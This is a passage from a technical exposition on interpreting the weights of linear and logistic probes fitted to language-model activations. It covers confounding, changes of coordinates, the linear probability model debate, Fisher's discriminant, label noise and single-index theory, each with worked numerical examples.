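The variance of h₁² is 2, so h₂ has variance 4. The covariance of h₁ with h₁² is zero because the normal distribution is symmetric, which means that h₁ is uncorrelated with both h₂ and y. The covariance of h₂ with y is 2. Least squares therefore gives

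w = (0, 2/4) = (0, 0.5),

with an intercept of 1. The prediction has variance 0.5²·4 = 1 and the target has variance 2, so R² is 0.5.

A flexible probe on h₁ alone would get an R² of 1. But someone who read these linear weights one by one would conclude that h₁ is irrelevant and that h₂ carries the property. Removing each coordinate in turn and refitting the linear probe would seem to confirm this, because R² stays at 0.5 without h₁ and falls to zero without h₂.

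The weight on h₂ comes from confounding with h₁. Favouring prompts with a high h₂ also favours those where h₁ is far from zero in either direction, so the average of h₁² rises while the average of h₁ stays at zero. Brannath and Scharpenberg prove that a coordinate is guaranteed a weight of zero for every m that doesn't depend on it if and only if its average given the other coordinates is a linear function of them. In the example, the average of h₂ given h₁ is h₁² − 1, which is not linear.

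They suggest adding squares and products of the other coordinates to the regression. With h₁² included, the weight on h₂ drops to zero and the fit is perfect. For a probe on 4,096 coordinates, though, this would add more than eight million terms.

The original weights are correct if a researcher wants to know what a linear function can read from the activation. It can only use h₂, because no linear function gets any information about y from h₁. An earlier layer might have computed the square and written it to h₂. But it would be a mistake to infer that h₁ contains no information about the property, or that h₂ contains information that h₁ lacks. Even when m is linear, a coordinate can get a large weight only because it helps cancel noise in other coordinates.

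### Changing the coordinates

The weights also depend on which coordinates we use to describe the activation. Suppose that we replace h by Ah, where A is an invertible d × d matrix, and fit the probe again. The covariance of the new activations is AΣAᵀ and their covariance with y is A Cov(h, y), so the new weights are

(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹A Cov(h, y) = A⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹Cov(h, y) = A⁻ᵀw,

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. The predictions don't change, because (A⁻ᵀw)·(Ah) = w·h. R² and the nonlinearity stay the same too.

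A probe's individual weights can change a great deal when its output is written in different coordinates. Suppose the output is h₁ + 2h₂. If we replace h₂ with the sum s = h₁ + h₂, the same output becomes 2s − h₁, so the weight on h₁ goes from 1 to −1 even though h₁ itself is unchanged. The original weight gave the effect of raising h₁ by one unit while h₂ stays fixed. The new weight gives the effect of raising h₁ by one unit while s stays fixed, which means lowering h₂ by the same amount.

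Berk and colleagues note that leaving out a variable can also reverse the sign of a coefficient if the variables are correlated. A probe fitted to a selected subset of neurons may therefore give one of them a positive weight even though a probe on the full layer gives it a negative one.

### When neurons are a meaningful basis

Reading weights one by one makes sense only if there is a reason to prefer the original coordinates. There is one in some parts of a network, such as the hidden layers of a transformer's feed-forward blocks, where a nonlinear function is applied to each coordinate, or neuron, separately. The function might, for example, replace negative numbers with zero. Rotating the coordinates just before that step would generally change what the network computes, so each neuron is a real unit of the computation.

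Most probes instead use the running sum to which all the layers add their outputs. The layers read from this sum and write to it through matrices. Apart from some details of the normalisation steps, one could rotate the sum, adjust the matrices to compensate, and get a network with the same outputs. The probe's weight on coordinate 1,203 would then differ. Training may still favour the original axes somewhat, since common optimisers adapt the step size for each parameter separately, but one would need evidence of this for the particular network.

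Even for real neurons, a large weight doesn't show that the neuron responds to the property by itself. Both coordinates in the y = h₁² example could be neurons, and their weights would be just as misleading.

### Standardising and cosines

Researchers often standardise activations before fitting a probe, by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Subtracting the mean changes only the intercept. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the coordinate's weight by the same number, so a weight of 0.01 on a coordinate with standard deviation 100 becomes a weight of 1. This makes weights easier to compare within a dataset. But the weights then depend on the spread of the activations, so they can differ between two datasets even if m is the same linear function in both.

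The usual standardisation, which scales w_j by the standard deviation of h_j, may not be the right one for measuring a coordinate's contribution. In Brannath and Scharpenberg's interpretation, the largest linear shift in the average of y is |w_j| times the standard deviation of the adjusted coordinate r_j. If the other coordinates account for 99% of the variance of h_j, the standard deviation of r_j is a tenth of that of h_j, and the standardised weight overstates the shift tenfold.

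The cosine between two probes' weight vectors also depends on the scale of the coordinates. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 1, and two probes have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). The cosine between them is 0. After standardising, the weights are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the cosine is 0.98. Standardising can also lower the cosine. Probes with weights (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, 1) have a cosine of 0.98, which falls to 0 after standardising. Such cases are plausible because some language models have a few coordinates with far larger values than the rest.

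Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it doesn't change cosines, but rescaling individual coordinates can. Many networks multiply each coordinate by a fixed learned number as the last step of normalisation. If none of these numbers is zero, activations saved just before and just after the multiplication contain the same information, but the cosine between two probes may differ.

The correlation between the two probes' outputs avoids this problem. For weight vectors w and v it is

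wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw · vᵀΣv),

and no invertible change of coordinates affects it. In the two numerical examples it is 0.98 and 0, the same as the cosines after standardising, because the coordinates are uncorrelated. It does depend on the prompts, through Σ, so a researcher has to state which prompts it refers to. The low cosines between Yao and colleagues' Twitter and Reddit probes could have come out differently on another scale. Their comparison of the two probes' top-ranked examples doesn't have this weakness, since it uses only the outputs.

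## Least squares with yes-or-no labels

Many properties that researchers probe for have only two values, so the label y is 1 or 0. Least squares then gives the best linear approximation to the probability m(h). Economists call this fit the linear probability model and disagree about whether to use it.

In *Making Regression Make Sense*, Angrist and Pischke (2009) defend the model, starting with a case where it is exact. The Rand Corporation randomly assigned nearly 6,000 people to different health insurance plans. About 87% of those with free care used some medical care in a given year, compared with 72% of those with a deductible. If we regress use of care on a 0/1 marker for the deductible, the slope is the difference between the two rates, about −0.15. The line matches both rates exactly because it only has to pass through two points.

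A probe on a single feature that is either on or off would be exact for the same reason. But activations usually take many values, and m(h) has to level off as it approaches 0 or 1.

### A line that misses a perfect rule

Suppose h is a single coordinate. Half of the examples have h = −1 and y = 0, a quarter have h = 1 and y = 1, and a quarter have h = 9 and y = 1. The mean of h is 2, its variance is 17, and its covariance with y is 1.5. The slope is therefore 1.5/17, or about 0.088, and the intercept is 0.5 − 2·0.088, or about 0.324.

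| h | Share of examples | Label | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 1/4 | 1 | 1.12 | 0.01 |

The prediction at h = 9 cannot be a probability. The prediction at h = 1 is a bigger problem because it falls below 0.5. If we call an example positive when its prediction exceeds 0.5, we misclassify every example at h = 1, and accuracy is 75%. Yet the data are separable, because any cutoff on h between −1 and 1 would classify every example correctly.

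The examples at h = 9 cause this. A line that gave the correct labels at −1 and 1 would predict 5 at h = 9. That prediction is on the right side of the cutoff, but its squared error is 16, so the least squares line is much flatter. Among lines that cross 0.5 at h = 0, and so classify everything correctly, the lowest mean squared error is 0.143, compared with 0.118 for the least squares line.

In this example a researcher could keep the line and lower the cutoff to 0.3. AUROC is already 1.

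The size of the errors also depends on h. For a 0/1 label, the noise variance is m(h)(1 − m(h)), which is greatest where m(h) is 0.5. In the table, h determines y, so there is no noise, and the errors differ only because the line is closer to m(h) at some points than at others. If a fifth of the examples at h = 1 had the label 0 instead, the noise variance would be 0.8·0.2 = 0.16 there and still zero at the other two points. Angrist and Pischke conclude that the errors of a linear probability model must vary in size unless the model has no inputs.

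Uneven noise makes the usual formula for standard errors wrong. A common response is to divide each squared error by an estimate of the noise variance, p(1 − p), where p is the prediction from a first fit. Angrist and Pischke advise against this because the estimated variances may be poor and, if m is curved, the weighted fit is just a different approximation to m that is harder to interpret and compare. In the example the method can't be used, since the estimated variance is negative (−0.13) at h = 9.

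### The dispute over the linear probability model

In *Results on the Bias and Inconsistency of Ordinary Least Squares*, Horrace and Oaxaca (2005) assume that the true probability follows a ramp, which equals a weighted sum β₀ + β·h when that sum is between 0 and 1, 0 when the sum is negative, and 1 when it is above 1. They prove that least squares is generally biased and inconsistent for β if the sum has any chance of falling outside the range from 0 to 1. An inconsistent estimate would miss β even with unlimited data. Because a large sample almost certainly contains at least one input whose sum is outside that range, they note the odd implication that the method could be reliable in small samples and unreliable in large ones.

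They suggest dropping the examples whose predictions fall outside the range and fitting again. In the three-point example this works perfectly. Without the examples at h = 9, the line is 0.5 + 0.5h, which fits the other two points exactly and also puts h = 9 on the right side of the cutoff. In general, one round of dropping may not help. Chen, Martin and Wooldridge (2025), in *Another Look at the Linear Probability Model and Nonlinear Index Models*, found that repeating it until no predictions fall outside the range does reduce the bias, and that the result is the same as fitting a ramp by least squares. (In some simulations the repetition left too few examples and got stuck in a loop.)

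Defenders of the linear model reply that β is the wrong quantity to estimate. Pischke argues in *Probit better than LPM?* that researchers want to know how much the probability changes with an input, and that a nonlinear model's coefficients don't give this directly. He adds that a nonlinear model with the wrong shape gets these changes wrong too, and nobody knows the right shape. Angrist's *Regression Recap* (2014) compares least squares with probit, which fits an S-shaped curve, on census data for 254,654 married women. Least squares estimates that having more than two children lowers the probability of employment by 0.162, and probit estimates 0.163.

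The lecture slides *Zombie Econometrics* object that no theory implies such agreement and that the claim is "sometimes not true". Chen and colleagues show when each side is right. With normally distributed inputs, the least squares slopes equal the average rates of change even for the ramp with most inputs on its flat parts. They know of no general theory beyond a few special cases, so they ran simulations with 1,000 examples each.

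The share of impossible predictions is a poor test of a linear model's fit. In one simulation, a normal input and a balanced 0/1 input determined the probability through a ramp function. About 18% of the predictions were impossible, but the average slope on the normal input was 0.320, close to the true average rate of change of 0.322. In another, one input was lognormal, with a long right tail, and the 0/1 input was unbalanced. Only 3% of the predictions were impossible, but the slope on the lognormal input was 0.149, compared with a true value of 0.178. *Do impossible fitted values really make LPM bad?* (2026) goes further and argues that the linear model's ability to produce impossible predictions is an advantage.

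An error in the length of w doesn't matter to someone who uses only its direction. If m(h) depends on h only through β₀ + β·h, then the gradient of m is a multiple of β at every h, so with normal activations w is also parallel to β. Horrace and Oaxaca's result still holds, but here it concerns only the length of w.

The direction can also be wrong when the activations are skewed. Chen and colleagues used the same ramp with equal coefficients in two of their simulations. With the normal and balanced inputs, the average weights were 0.244 and 0.251, so the direction was nearly right. With the lognormal and unbalanced inputs, they were 0.130 and 0.235, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that the second input counted almost twice as much as the first.

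Allison (2017), in *In Defense of Logit*, accepts that between probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, a line is extremely close to the logistic curve, the S-shaped curve behind logistic loss. A line that meets the curve at 0.2 and 0.8 stays within 0.02 of it in between, so the curve's shape hardly matters in this range. This may help a probe for a property that the activations predict weakly. It is less relevant to a very accurate probe, because most of its inputs must have probabilities near 0 or 1, where the curve bends.

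### Equivalence with Fisher's discriminant

The formula for w becomes simpler when y is 0 or 1, and it shows what the fit has to do with the two classes. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average activations of the positive and negative examples, so that δ = μ₁ − μ₀. The covariance of the activations with the label is

Cov(h, y) = E[hy] − E[h]E[y] = πμ₁ − π(πμ₁ + (1 − π)μ₀) = π(1 − π)δ.

The covariance of the activations has a part from variation within the classes and a part from the distance between their means:

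Σ = Σ_W + π(1 − π)δδᵀ.

Here Σ_W is πΣ₁ + (1 − π)Σ₀, the average of the two classes' covariances weighted by their shares, and δδᵀ is the table whose entry for coordinates j and k is δ_jδ_k. Substituting both into Σw = Cov(h, y) gives

Σ_W w + π(1 − π)(δ·w)δ = π(1 − π)δ,

and so

Σ_W w = π(1 − π)(1 − δ·w)δ.

Since δ·w is a single number, the right side is a multiple of δ, and w must be a multiple of Σ_W⁻¹δ. To find the multiple, write D² for δᵀΣ_W⁻¹δ, the squared distance between the class means measured relative to the spread within the classes. Multiplying both sides by δᵀΣ_W⁻¹ and solving for δ·w gives 1 − δ·w = 1/(1 + π(1 − π)D²). The weights are therefore

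w = [π(1 − π) / (1 + π(1 − π)D²)] · Σ_W⁻¹δ.

The direction Σ_W⁻¹δ is called Fisher's linear discriminant. It maximises the squared gap between the two classes' average scores relative to the variance of scores within the classes. The derivation needs finite variances and an invertible Σ_W, but no assumption about the shape of the classes, which can be skewed, consist of several clusters, or have different covariances.

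For example, let half of the examples be positive, let δ = (2, 0), and let both coordinates have variance 1 and correlation 0.8 within each class. Then Σ_W⁻¹δ is (5.56, −4.44) and D² is 11.1. The factor in front is 0.25/(1 + 0.25·11.1), or about 0.066, which gives

w = (0.368, −0.294).

The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, but its weight is four fifths the size of the first coordinate's. It gets this weight because it helps cancel variation in the first coordinate that is unrelated to the label. If the classes are normally distributed, a probe on both coordinates is about 95% accurate, and a probe on the first alone is 84% accurate. The weights would be parallel to δ if the coordinates were uncorrelated within the classes and had equal variances.

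Statistical Horizons' *Better Predicted Probabilities* uses the equivalence to turn a least squares fit into predictions between 0 and 1. Dividing the least squares weights by the mean squared error cancels the factor in front and leaves Σ_W⁻¹δ. When both classes are normal with the same covariance, these are the coefficients of the logistic curve that gives the true probability, though the intercept must also be adjusted. The method doesn't correct the error in the three-point example, where the classes aren't normal. The prediction at h = 9 becomes 0.995, but the prediction at h = 1 is 0.32, still on the wrong side of 0.5.

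### Where the discriminant falls short

Sadeghi and Becker note that no other score has a higher AUROC than Fisher's discriminant if the classes are normal with a shared covariance. Without that condition, the least squares direction may fail to separate separable data at any cutoff. Take four equally common activations:

| h₁ | h₂ | Label | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.14 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.42 |
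| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 25 | 6 | 1 | 1.05 |

The sign of h₁ always gives the correct label, but the probe's weights, (0.062, −0.138), rank the second activation above the third. No cutoff on the probe's output classifies more than 75% of the activations correctly. The outlier at (25, 6) causes this misranking. A large weight on h₁ would push the outlier's prediction far above 1, so least squares fits a negative weight on h₂ to lower it. That negative weight also raises the prediction for the activation with h₂ = −1.

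The share of positive examples, π, can also affect w. If both classes have the same covariance, Σ_W doesn't depend on π, so changing π changes only the length of w. If the covariances differ, changing π can also change its direction. Suppose that δ is again (2, 0) and all variances are 1, but the two coordinates are uncorrelated among negatives and have a correlation of 0.8 among positives. The direction of w is then (1, −0.8π), which is (1, −0.08) with 10% positives and (1, −0.72) with 90%. Two researchers could therefore draw from the same pools of true and false statements and get noticeably different "truth directions" only because they mixed them in different proportions.

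Even when both classes are normal with the same variance, 0.5 is the wrong cutoff for least squares predictions if the classes are unequal in size. Suppose h is one coordinate with variance 1 in each class, a mean of 0 for negatives and a mean of 2 for positives, and 10% of the examples are positive. The least squares prediction reaches 0.5 only at h = 3.22, so this cutoff finds 11% of the positives. The true probability reaches 0.5 at h = 2.10, and a cutoff there finds 46%. The two cutoffs differ much less in overall accuracy, at 91% and 93%, because always answering "no" already gets 90%. A least squares probe for something rare, such as deceptive answers, should therefore use a cutoff chosen on held-out examples.

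### Mislabelled examples

Labels are often wrong, because annotators misread a text or a model generated the labels. Suppose that each label flips with probability ε, regardless of h. The probability that an observed label is 1 is then

(1 − ε)m(h) + ε(1 − m(h)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)m(h).

If each label is flipped with probability ε, independently of the activation h, the probability that the label is 1 changes from m(h) to ε + (1 − 2ε)m(h). This is a linear function of m(h), so the best linear approximation changes in the same way. Its weights become (1 − 2ε)w and its intercept becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)b. Flipping 10% of labels shrinks the weights from (0.368, −0.294) to (0.294, −0.235) without changing their direction. If ε is below 0.5, the set of activations with predictions above 0.5 also stays the same.

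Flipping labels makes the direction harder to estimate from a limited sample. The weights shrink but the labels vary as much as before, so if a fraction ε of labels is flipped, a researcher needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many examples for the same precision, or somewhat more if the probe fits well. With a fifth of labels flipped, that is at least 2.8 times as many.

Giles (2012), in *Yet Another Reason for Avoiding the Linear Probability Model*, treats mislabelling as a decisive objection to the linear model because its parameters are no longer identified, meaning that no amount of data could reveal them. He is right about the length of w. The noisy labels determine only the product (1 − 2ε)w, and small weights with clean labels give the same product as larger weights with noisy ones. But all of these possible weights have the same direction, as long as fewer than half of the labels are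 flipped. His objection is therefore serious for an economist who wants to know how much a policy changes a probability, but much less so for a researcher who wants a direction.

Logistic loss doesn't have the same simple rule. *Misclassification of the Dependent Variable in a Discrete-Response Setting* shows that mislabelling makes logistic coefficients biased and inconsistent, though modelling the errors can correct for this.

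If the two kinds of mistake aren't equally common, with a share α₀ of the negatives labeled 1 and a share α₁ of the positives labeled 0, the multiplier becomes 1 − α₀ − α₁. *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* (Meyer and Mittag, 2014) attributes this more general result to Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton. The direction of w is again unchanged, but 0.5 is no longer the right cutoff. If annotators miss 30% of the positives and make no other mistakes, a prediction of 0.5 under the noisy labels corresponds to 0.71 under clean ones, so a probe that keeps the 0.5 cutoff will call too few examples positive.

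All of this requires the errors to be unrelated to h, which is doubtful when some inputs are harder to label than others. Suppose that an activation has two independent coordinates. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second is 1 for fluent statements and −1 for clumsy ones. Half of the statements are true and half are fluent. With correct labels, a probe for truth has weights (0.5, 0). If the annotators accept a fifth of the fluent falsehoods as true, only 5% of all labels are wrong, but the weights become (0.45, 0.05), so the probe scores fluent statements higher than clumsy ones that are equally true. More examples from the same annotators wouldn't remove the weight on fluency, so a researcher who suspects this problem has to recheck some of the labels.

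## Logistic regression and other losses

Most researchers who probe for a yes-or-no property use logistic loss instead of least squares. Such a probe turns its score s = b + w·h into the probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). This assumes that the log-odds, log(m(h)/(1 − m(h))), are a linear function of h. If they aren't, the fitted score is generally not the best linear approximation to the log-odds in squared error, and the weights aren't those of the best linear approximation to m(h) either.

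### The closest logistic model

At an activation h, the label is 1 with probability m = m(h). A prediction p at that activation has an average logistic loss of

−m log p − (1 − m) log(1 − p).

This is the sum of a term that depends only on m and the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(m, p) = m log(m/p) + (1 − m) log((1 − m)/(1 − p)),

which is zero when p = m and positive otherwise. With unlimited examples, logistic regression therefore finds the b and w whose predictions have the smallest divergence from m(h), averaged over the activations. As with least squares, replacing every label with its true probability wouldn't change the population weights.

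These values of b and w are the pseudo-true parameters. Halbert White proved in 1982 that maximum likelihood estimates, including those from logistic regression, converge to such values when the model is wrong. *Kullback-Leibler aggregation and misspecified generalized linear models* (2009) restates his result, which requires some regularity conditions and a unique minimum. *Estimating the logistic regression equation when the model is incorrect* (2026) uses the name "least false" parameter. In Part II, Buja and colleagues drop the idea of a true model and use the logistic model only to come up with a loss.

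Econometricians tend to be more concerned about this. Guggisberg (2018), in *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors*, sees little justification for robust standard errors in models of this kind, since misspecification usually makes the estimates inconsistent. Freedman raised the same objection. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) takes a position in between, that the procedure does estimate the pseudo-true parameter, but that this is dangerous if the scientific question was about something else. For a probe, the question is usually about direction, so it matters whether the estimated direction is still correct when the rest of the model is wrong.

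Suppose the true probability is 0.5 at one activation, where the probe predicts 0.6, and 0.99 at another, where it predicts 0.999. The divergences are 0.020 and 0.014, so logistic regression penalizes the two errors about equally. Squared error in the probability would be over 100 times as large for the first error as for the second, while squared error in the log-odds would be about one-thirtieth as large. Logistic regression falls between these two losses in how much weight it gives the first error relative to the second.

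### Which examples decide the fit

Setting the derivatives of the average loss to zero gives

E[y − σ(b + w·h)] = 0 and E[(y − σ(b + w·h))h] = 0.

These are the normal equations with σ(b + w·h) in place of b + w·h, so the average predicted probability equals the share of positives, and the errors are uncorrelated with every coordinate of h.

A small change in the score s changes the predicted probability p by p(1 − p) times as much, a factor of 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Tilting w slightly therefore mainly changes the predictions near the boundary, so the examples there affect w most. For small errors, the divergence is approximately p(1 − p)/2 times the squared error in the log-odds, so logistic regression is roughly a least squares fit to the log-odds that gives the most weight to uncertain examples.

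Earlier, an outlier at h = 9 dragged a least squares line to the wrong side of 0.5 at h = 1. Here are the same three activations with some noise in the labels, so that the data are no longer separable and the logistic weights are finite:

| h | Share of examples | True probability | Least squares | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 1/4 | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

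The logistic fit has a slope of 1.39, and the examples at h = 9 have almost no effect on it. Their score is about 12.5, so their predicted probability is almost exactly 1.

Distant examples are harmless only if their labels agree with the probe. Suppose we change the label to 0 for a tenth of the examples at h = 9, which is 2.5% of all examples. The logistic slope falls to 0.39, and the prediction at h = 1 drops from 0.80 to 0.50. The least squares slope changes much less, from 0.074 to 0.063. A confident mistake has an error close to 1 in the logistic equations, which multiply that error by h, so mistakes at h = 9 have a large effect. A few wrong labels on extreme activations can therefore harm a logistic probe more than a least squares one.

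The changed example also shows that the logistic weights don't give the best line through the log-odds. A least-squares line through the three true log-odds would have a slope of 0.33.

### Normal classes with a common covariance

Suppose that the positives and negatives are both normally distributed with covariance Σ_W. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds at h are log(π/(1 − π)) plus the log of the ratio of the two densities. Each log density contains the same quadratic term, −hᵀΣ_W⁻¹h/2, and the two cancel. What remains is linear in h, with weights

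w = Σ_W⁻¹δ.

The logistic model is then true, and its weights point along Fisher's discriminant, as the least squares weights do. In the two-coordinate example with δ = (2, 0) and a within-class correlation of 0.8, the logistic weights are (5.56, −4.44) and the least squares weights are (0.368, −0.294). The cosine between them is 1, but the logistic weights are about 15 times longer. In general, the ratio of the lengths is 1/(π(1 − π)) + D², where D² is again the squared distance between the class means. This ratio is at least 4 and grows as the classes move apart.

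### When the label depends on one direction

The two methods can agree even when the logistic model is false. Suppose that the label depends on h only through v·h for some vector v, so that m(h) = g(v·h), where g can have any shape. Statisticians call this a single-index model. Suppose also that the activations have an elliptical distribution, which we get by stretching, rotating and shifting a distribution that looks the same from every direction. The normal distribution is one example, but others have much heavier tails.

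Elliptical distributions have a convenient property. Among inputs with the same value of v·h, the average activation is a linear function of that value:

E[h | v·h] = E[h] + Σv(v·h − v·E[h])/(vᵀΣv).

Since m(h) varies only with v·h, the covariance of h with y equals the covariance of this average with y. That gives

Cov(h, y) = Σv · Cov(v·h, y)/Var(v·h).

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ removes the Σ on the right, and so

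w = v · Cov(v·h, y)/Var(v·h).

So the least squares weights are a multiple of v for all elliptical activations, as they were for normal ones, whatever the shape of g. The multiple is the slope from regressing y on v·h alone. *The Lagrange approach in the monotone single index model* (2018) notes that the estimated direction converges at the usual rate however badly the line seems to fit the data. *Score estimation in the monotone single index model* (2017) calls such estimates "link-free", where the link is the function that connects v·h to the average target.

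### A thresholded normal variable

Let h be normal, and let y = 1 whenever v·h exceeds a threshold. Write τ for the standard deviation of v·h, and let the threshold lie t standard deviations above its mean. If z is v·h after standardising, then

Cov(v·h, y) = τ ∫ zφ(z) dz, with z running from t to infinity,

where φ is the standard normal density. The derivative of φ(z) is −zφ(z), so the integral equals φ(t). Dividing τφ(t) by the variance τ² gives

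w = (φ(t)/τ)v.

If two coordinates have variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and y = 1 when h₁ is positive, then w = (0.399, 0). The second coordinate predicts the label quite well by itself, but it gets no weight because it adds no information about the label beyond the first. Raising the threshold on h₁ from 0 to 2 leaves 2.3% of examples positive and shrinks w to (0.054, 0) without changing its direction.

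Although h₁ determines the label, R² is only 0.64 when the threshold is at zero, so a probe's direction can be exactly right even when its R² is poor.

The logistic weights have no finite value here because the data are separable. If we add independent normal noise to h₁ before applying the threshold, the weights become finite. The logistic curve is slightly the wrong shape for these labels, but the weights still point along h₁.

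### Why other losses agree

For elliptical activations, logistic regression and least squares agree even if the label doesn't depend on a single direction. The logistic equations imply that

Cov(h, y) = Cov(h, σ(b + w·h)).

The right side involves only the probe's output, which depends on h through w·h alone, so it equals kΣw for some positive number k by the same argument as before. Multiplying both sides by Σ⁻¹ gives Σ⁻¹Cov(h, y) = kw, so the least squares weight vector, Σ⁻¹Cov(h, y), points in the same direction as w. We need the single-index assumption only to show that this direction is v.

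David Brillinger published the least squares result for normal inputs in the early 1980s. Ruud (1983), in *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, found conditions under which misspecified discrete choice models also estimate their coefficients correctly up to scale, though he considered these conditions too restrictive to apply in general. Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, covered a wide class of losses. Their result requires the loss to be convex in the score, the average loss to have a proper minimum, and the average of every linear combination of the inputs, given v·h, to be linear in v·h.

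Park and Weisberg (1995), in *Fisher Consistency of GEE Models Under Link Misspecification*, give a short proof of this kind of result. They replace any probe's score at each input with its average score over all inputs with the same v·h. Because the label depends on h only through v·h, this removes only variation unrelated to the label, which can't raise the average loss if the loss is convex. By the linearity condition, the averaged score is a linear function of v·h, so it is the score of a linear probe along v. Some probe along v is therefore at least as good as any other probe. If the loss is strictly convex, as squared and logistic loss are, the best probe must point along v.

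The proof doesn't cover a ridge penalty, because the replacement probe may have longer weights than the original.

The scale in "up to scale" can be zero. If a label depends only on how far v·h is from its mean, as in the y = h² example, both losses give zero weights, so we can't recover v from them.

The linearity condition can hold without an elliptical distribution. For example, two normal classes with a common covariance combine into a two-humped distribution, which isn't elliptical. But for v = Σ_W⁻¹δ, the average activation given v·h is the same linear function in both classes, so the condition holds for this v and the proof covers this case too, including for losses other than squared and logistic.

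### Classes with different covariances

For normal classes with covariances Σ₁ and Σ₀, the logistic equations lead to

w ∝ (πk₁Σ₁ + (1 − π)k₀Σ₀)⁻¹δ,

where k₁ and k₀ are the averages of p(1 − p) over the positives and the negatives, and p is the probe's prediction. Least squares has the same formula without k₁ and k₀. Logistic regression therefore gives more influence to the covariance of whichever class lies closer to the boundary.

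In the earlier example where the two coordinates are correlated only among the positives, least squares gives the direction (1, −0.08) with 10% positives. Solving the logistic equations numerically gives about (1, −0.25). Because the positives are rare, the probe assigns many of them intermediate probabilities, so k₁ is about 0.16. Most negatives are far from the boundary, so k₀ is about 0.04. The positives' covariance therefore contributes 31% of the logistic mixture, compared with 10% for least squares.

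The true log-odds contain a quadratic term, so the ideal boundary is curved and neither direction is the right one. If two probes disagree in this way, a researcher shouldn't assume that only one of them has identified the property.

### Clustered and skewed activations

Suppose the activations form three tight clusters at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), with probabilities of a positive label of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.999, respectively. A linear function of two coordinates has three free parameters, so least squares and logistic regression can both match all three probabilities exactly. The least-squares weights are the differences in probability from the cluster at the origin, (0.40, 0.50). The logistic regression weights are the corresponding differences in log-odds, (2.20, 6.91). The cosine between the two weight vectors is 0.93, but the second weight is 1.25 times the first in the least-squares probe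 and more than three times the first in the logistic regression probe.

The two probes make the same predictions on every example, so we can't use any held-out score to choose between them. There is also no single true v, because almost any direction assigns a different value of v·h to each cluster, and we can then write the three probabilities as a function of that value. A dataset built from a few templates may come close to this situation if each template produces its own cluster.

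Skewed inputs can also change the estimated direction. Park and Weisberg simulated 40 subjects with four observations each, with a target that was quadratic in a weighted sum of two inputs, and fitted a linear model. With normally distributed inputs, the estimated direction was close to the true one. With exponential inputs, which have a long right tail, it was still close when the true weights were (1, 1). When they were (1, −1), the estimate was off by an average of 26 degrees over 20 repetitions, compared with an expected 45 degrees for a direction chosen at random.

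The linearity condition accounts for the difference. If h₁ and h₂ are independent exponential variables with mean 1, the average of h₁ given their sum is half the sum, which is linear. The average of h₁ given their difference u = h₁ − h₂ is 0.5 when u is negative and u + 0.5 when u is positive, so it has a kink at zero and is not linear.

Duan and Li (1991), in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, bounded the error of least squares when the link isn't linear. This bound would be useful for probing, but a researcher would first have to measure how far the activations are from satisfying the condition.

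### Two relevant directions

If the label depends on two directions, logistic regression and least squares can give parallel weights that are still misleading. For example, let the activations h₁ and h₂ be independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let y = 1 when h₁ > 0 and h₂ > 1, and y = 0 otherwise. The least squares weights are (0.063, 0.121), and the logistic weights are parallel to these because the activations are elliptically distributed.

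Now suppose another prompt set has a mean of −1 for h₁ and 1 for h₂. The first requirement becomes the harder one to meet, and the least squares weights become (0.121, 0.063). The logistic weights change direction in the same way. Within each prompt set, the least squares and logistic weights have a cosine of 1, but the weights from the two sets have a cosine of only 0.82 with each other. Finding the same direction with a different loss therefore doesn't show that the property has a single direction.

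Agreement isn't guaranteed for other convex losses in this example. Li and Duan's theorem applies only when the label depends on one direction, and the shortcut through the logistic equations works only for losses whose equations have the form of an average of (y − prediction)h. The equations for hinge loss, which support vector machines use, don't have this form.

Buja and colleagues suggest a check that works for any loss. A researcher refits the model several times, each time giving the most weight to examples near a different value of one input, and sees whether the coefficient stays the same. In their homelessness data, the coefficient for minority share was negative where that share was low and positive where it was high. A researcher could do this for a probe by giving the most weight to examples near different values of the probe's score or of a principal component, one of the directions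 in which the activations vary most. If the direction of w changes with the example weights, a single direction summarizes the relation poorly.

### Are language-model activations elliptical?

No one seems to have measured this directly. Park and Weisberg expected the linearity condition to hold at least approximately in many problems, but they were thinking of ordinary regression data, and data from prompts written for a probe may not satisfy it as closely.

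In an elliptical distribution, every projection onto a line has the same shape apart from its centre and width. If an accurate truth probe's scores have two peaks but the activations have only one along most other directions, the distribution isn't elliptical. This pattern is probably common, because researchers often build datasets from clearly true and clearly false sentences. The linearity condition can still hold, as the example of two normal classes shows, so two peaks alone don't mean that different losses will disagree.

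The closest available evidence comes from comparing the directions fitted with different losses. Yao and colleagues reduced activations from Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B to 64 principal components, then trained probes on them with logistic loss and with hinge loss. The cosine between the two weight vectors stayed close to 1 across layers on both the Twitter and the Reddit questions, and the two probes ranked the examples almost identically.

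This is what we would expect if the activations satisfied Li and Duan's conditions, but it is a weak test of them. Logistic and hinge loss both penalise confident correct answers little or not at all, and both grow roughly linearly for confident mistakes, so they would probably give similar probes on many datasets that violate the conditions. Squared loss would make a better comparison because it penalises scores that are too far on the correct side, but Yao and colleagues didn't fit a least squares probe.

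On the Reddit questions, the cosine between the trained probes and the difference of means δ was only about 0.5. Even when all the conditions hold, δ is proportional to Σv, which usually points in a different direction from v, so the low cosine isn't evidence against elliptical activations.

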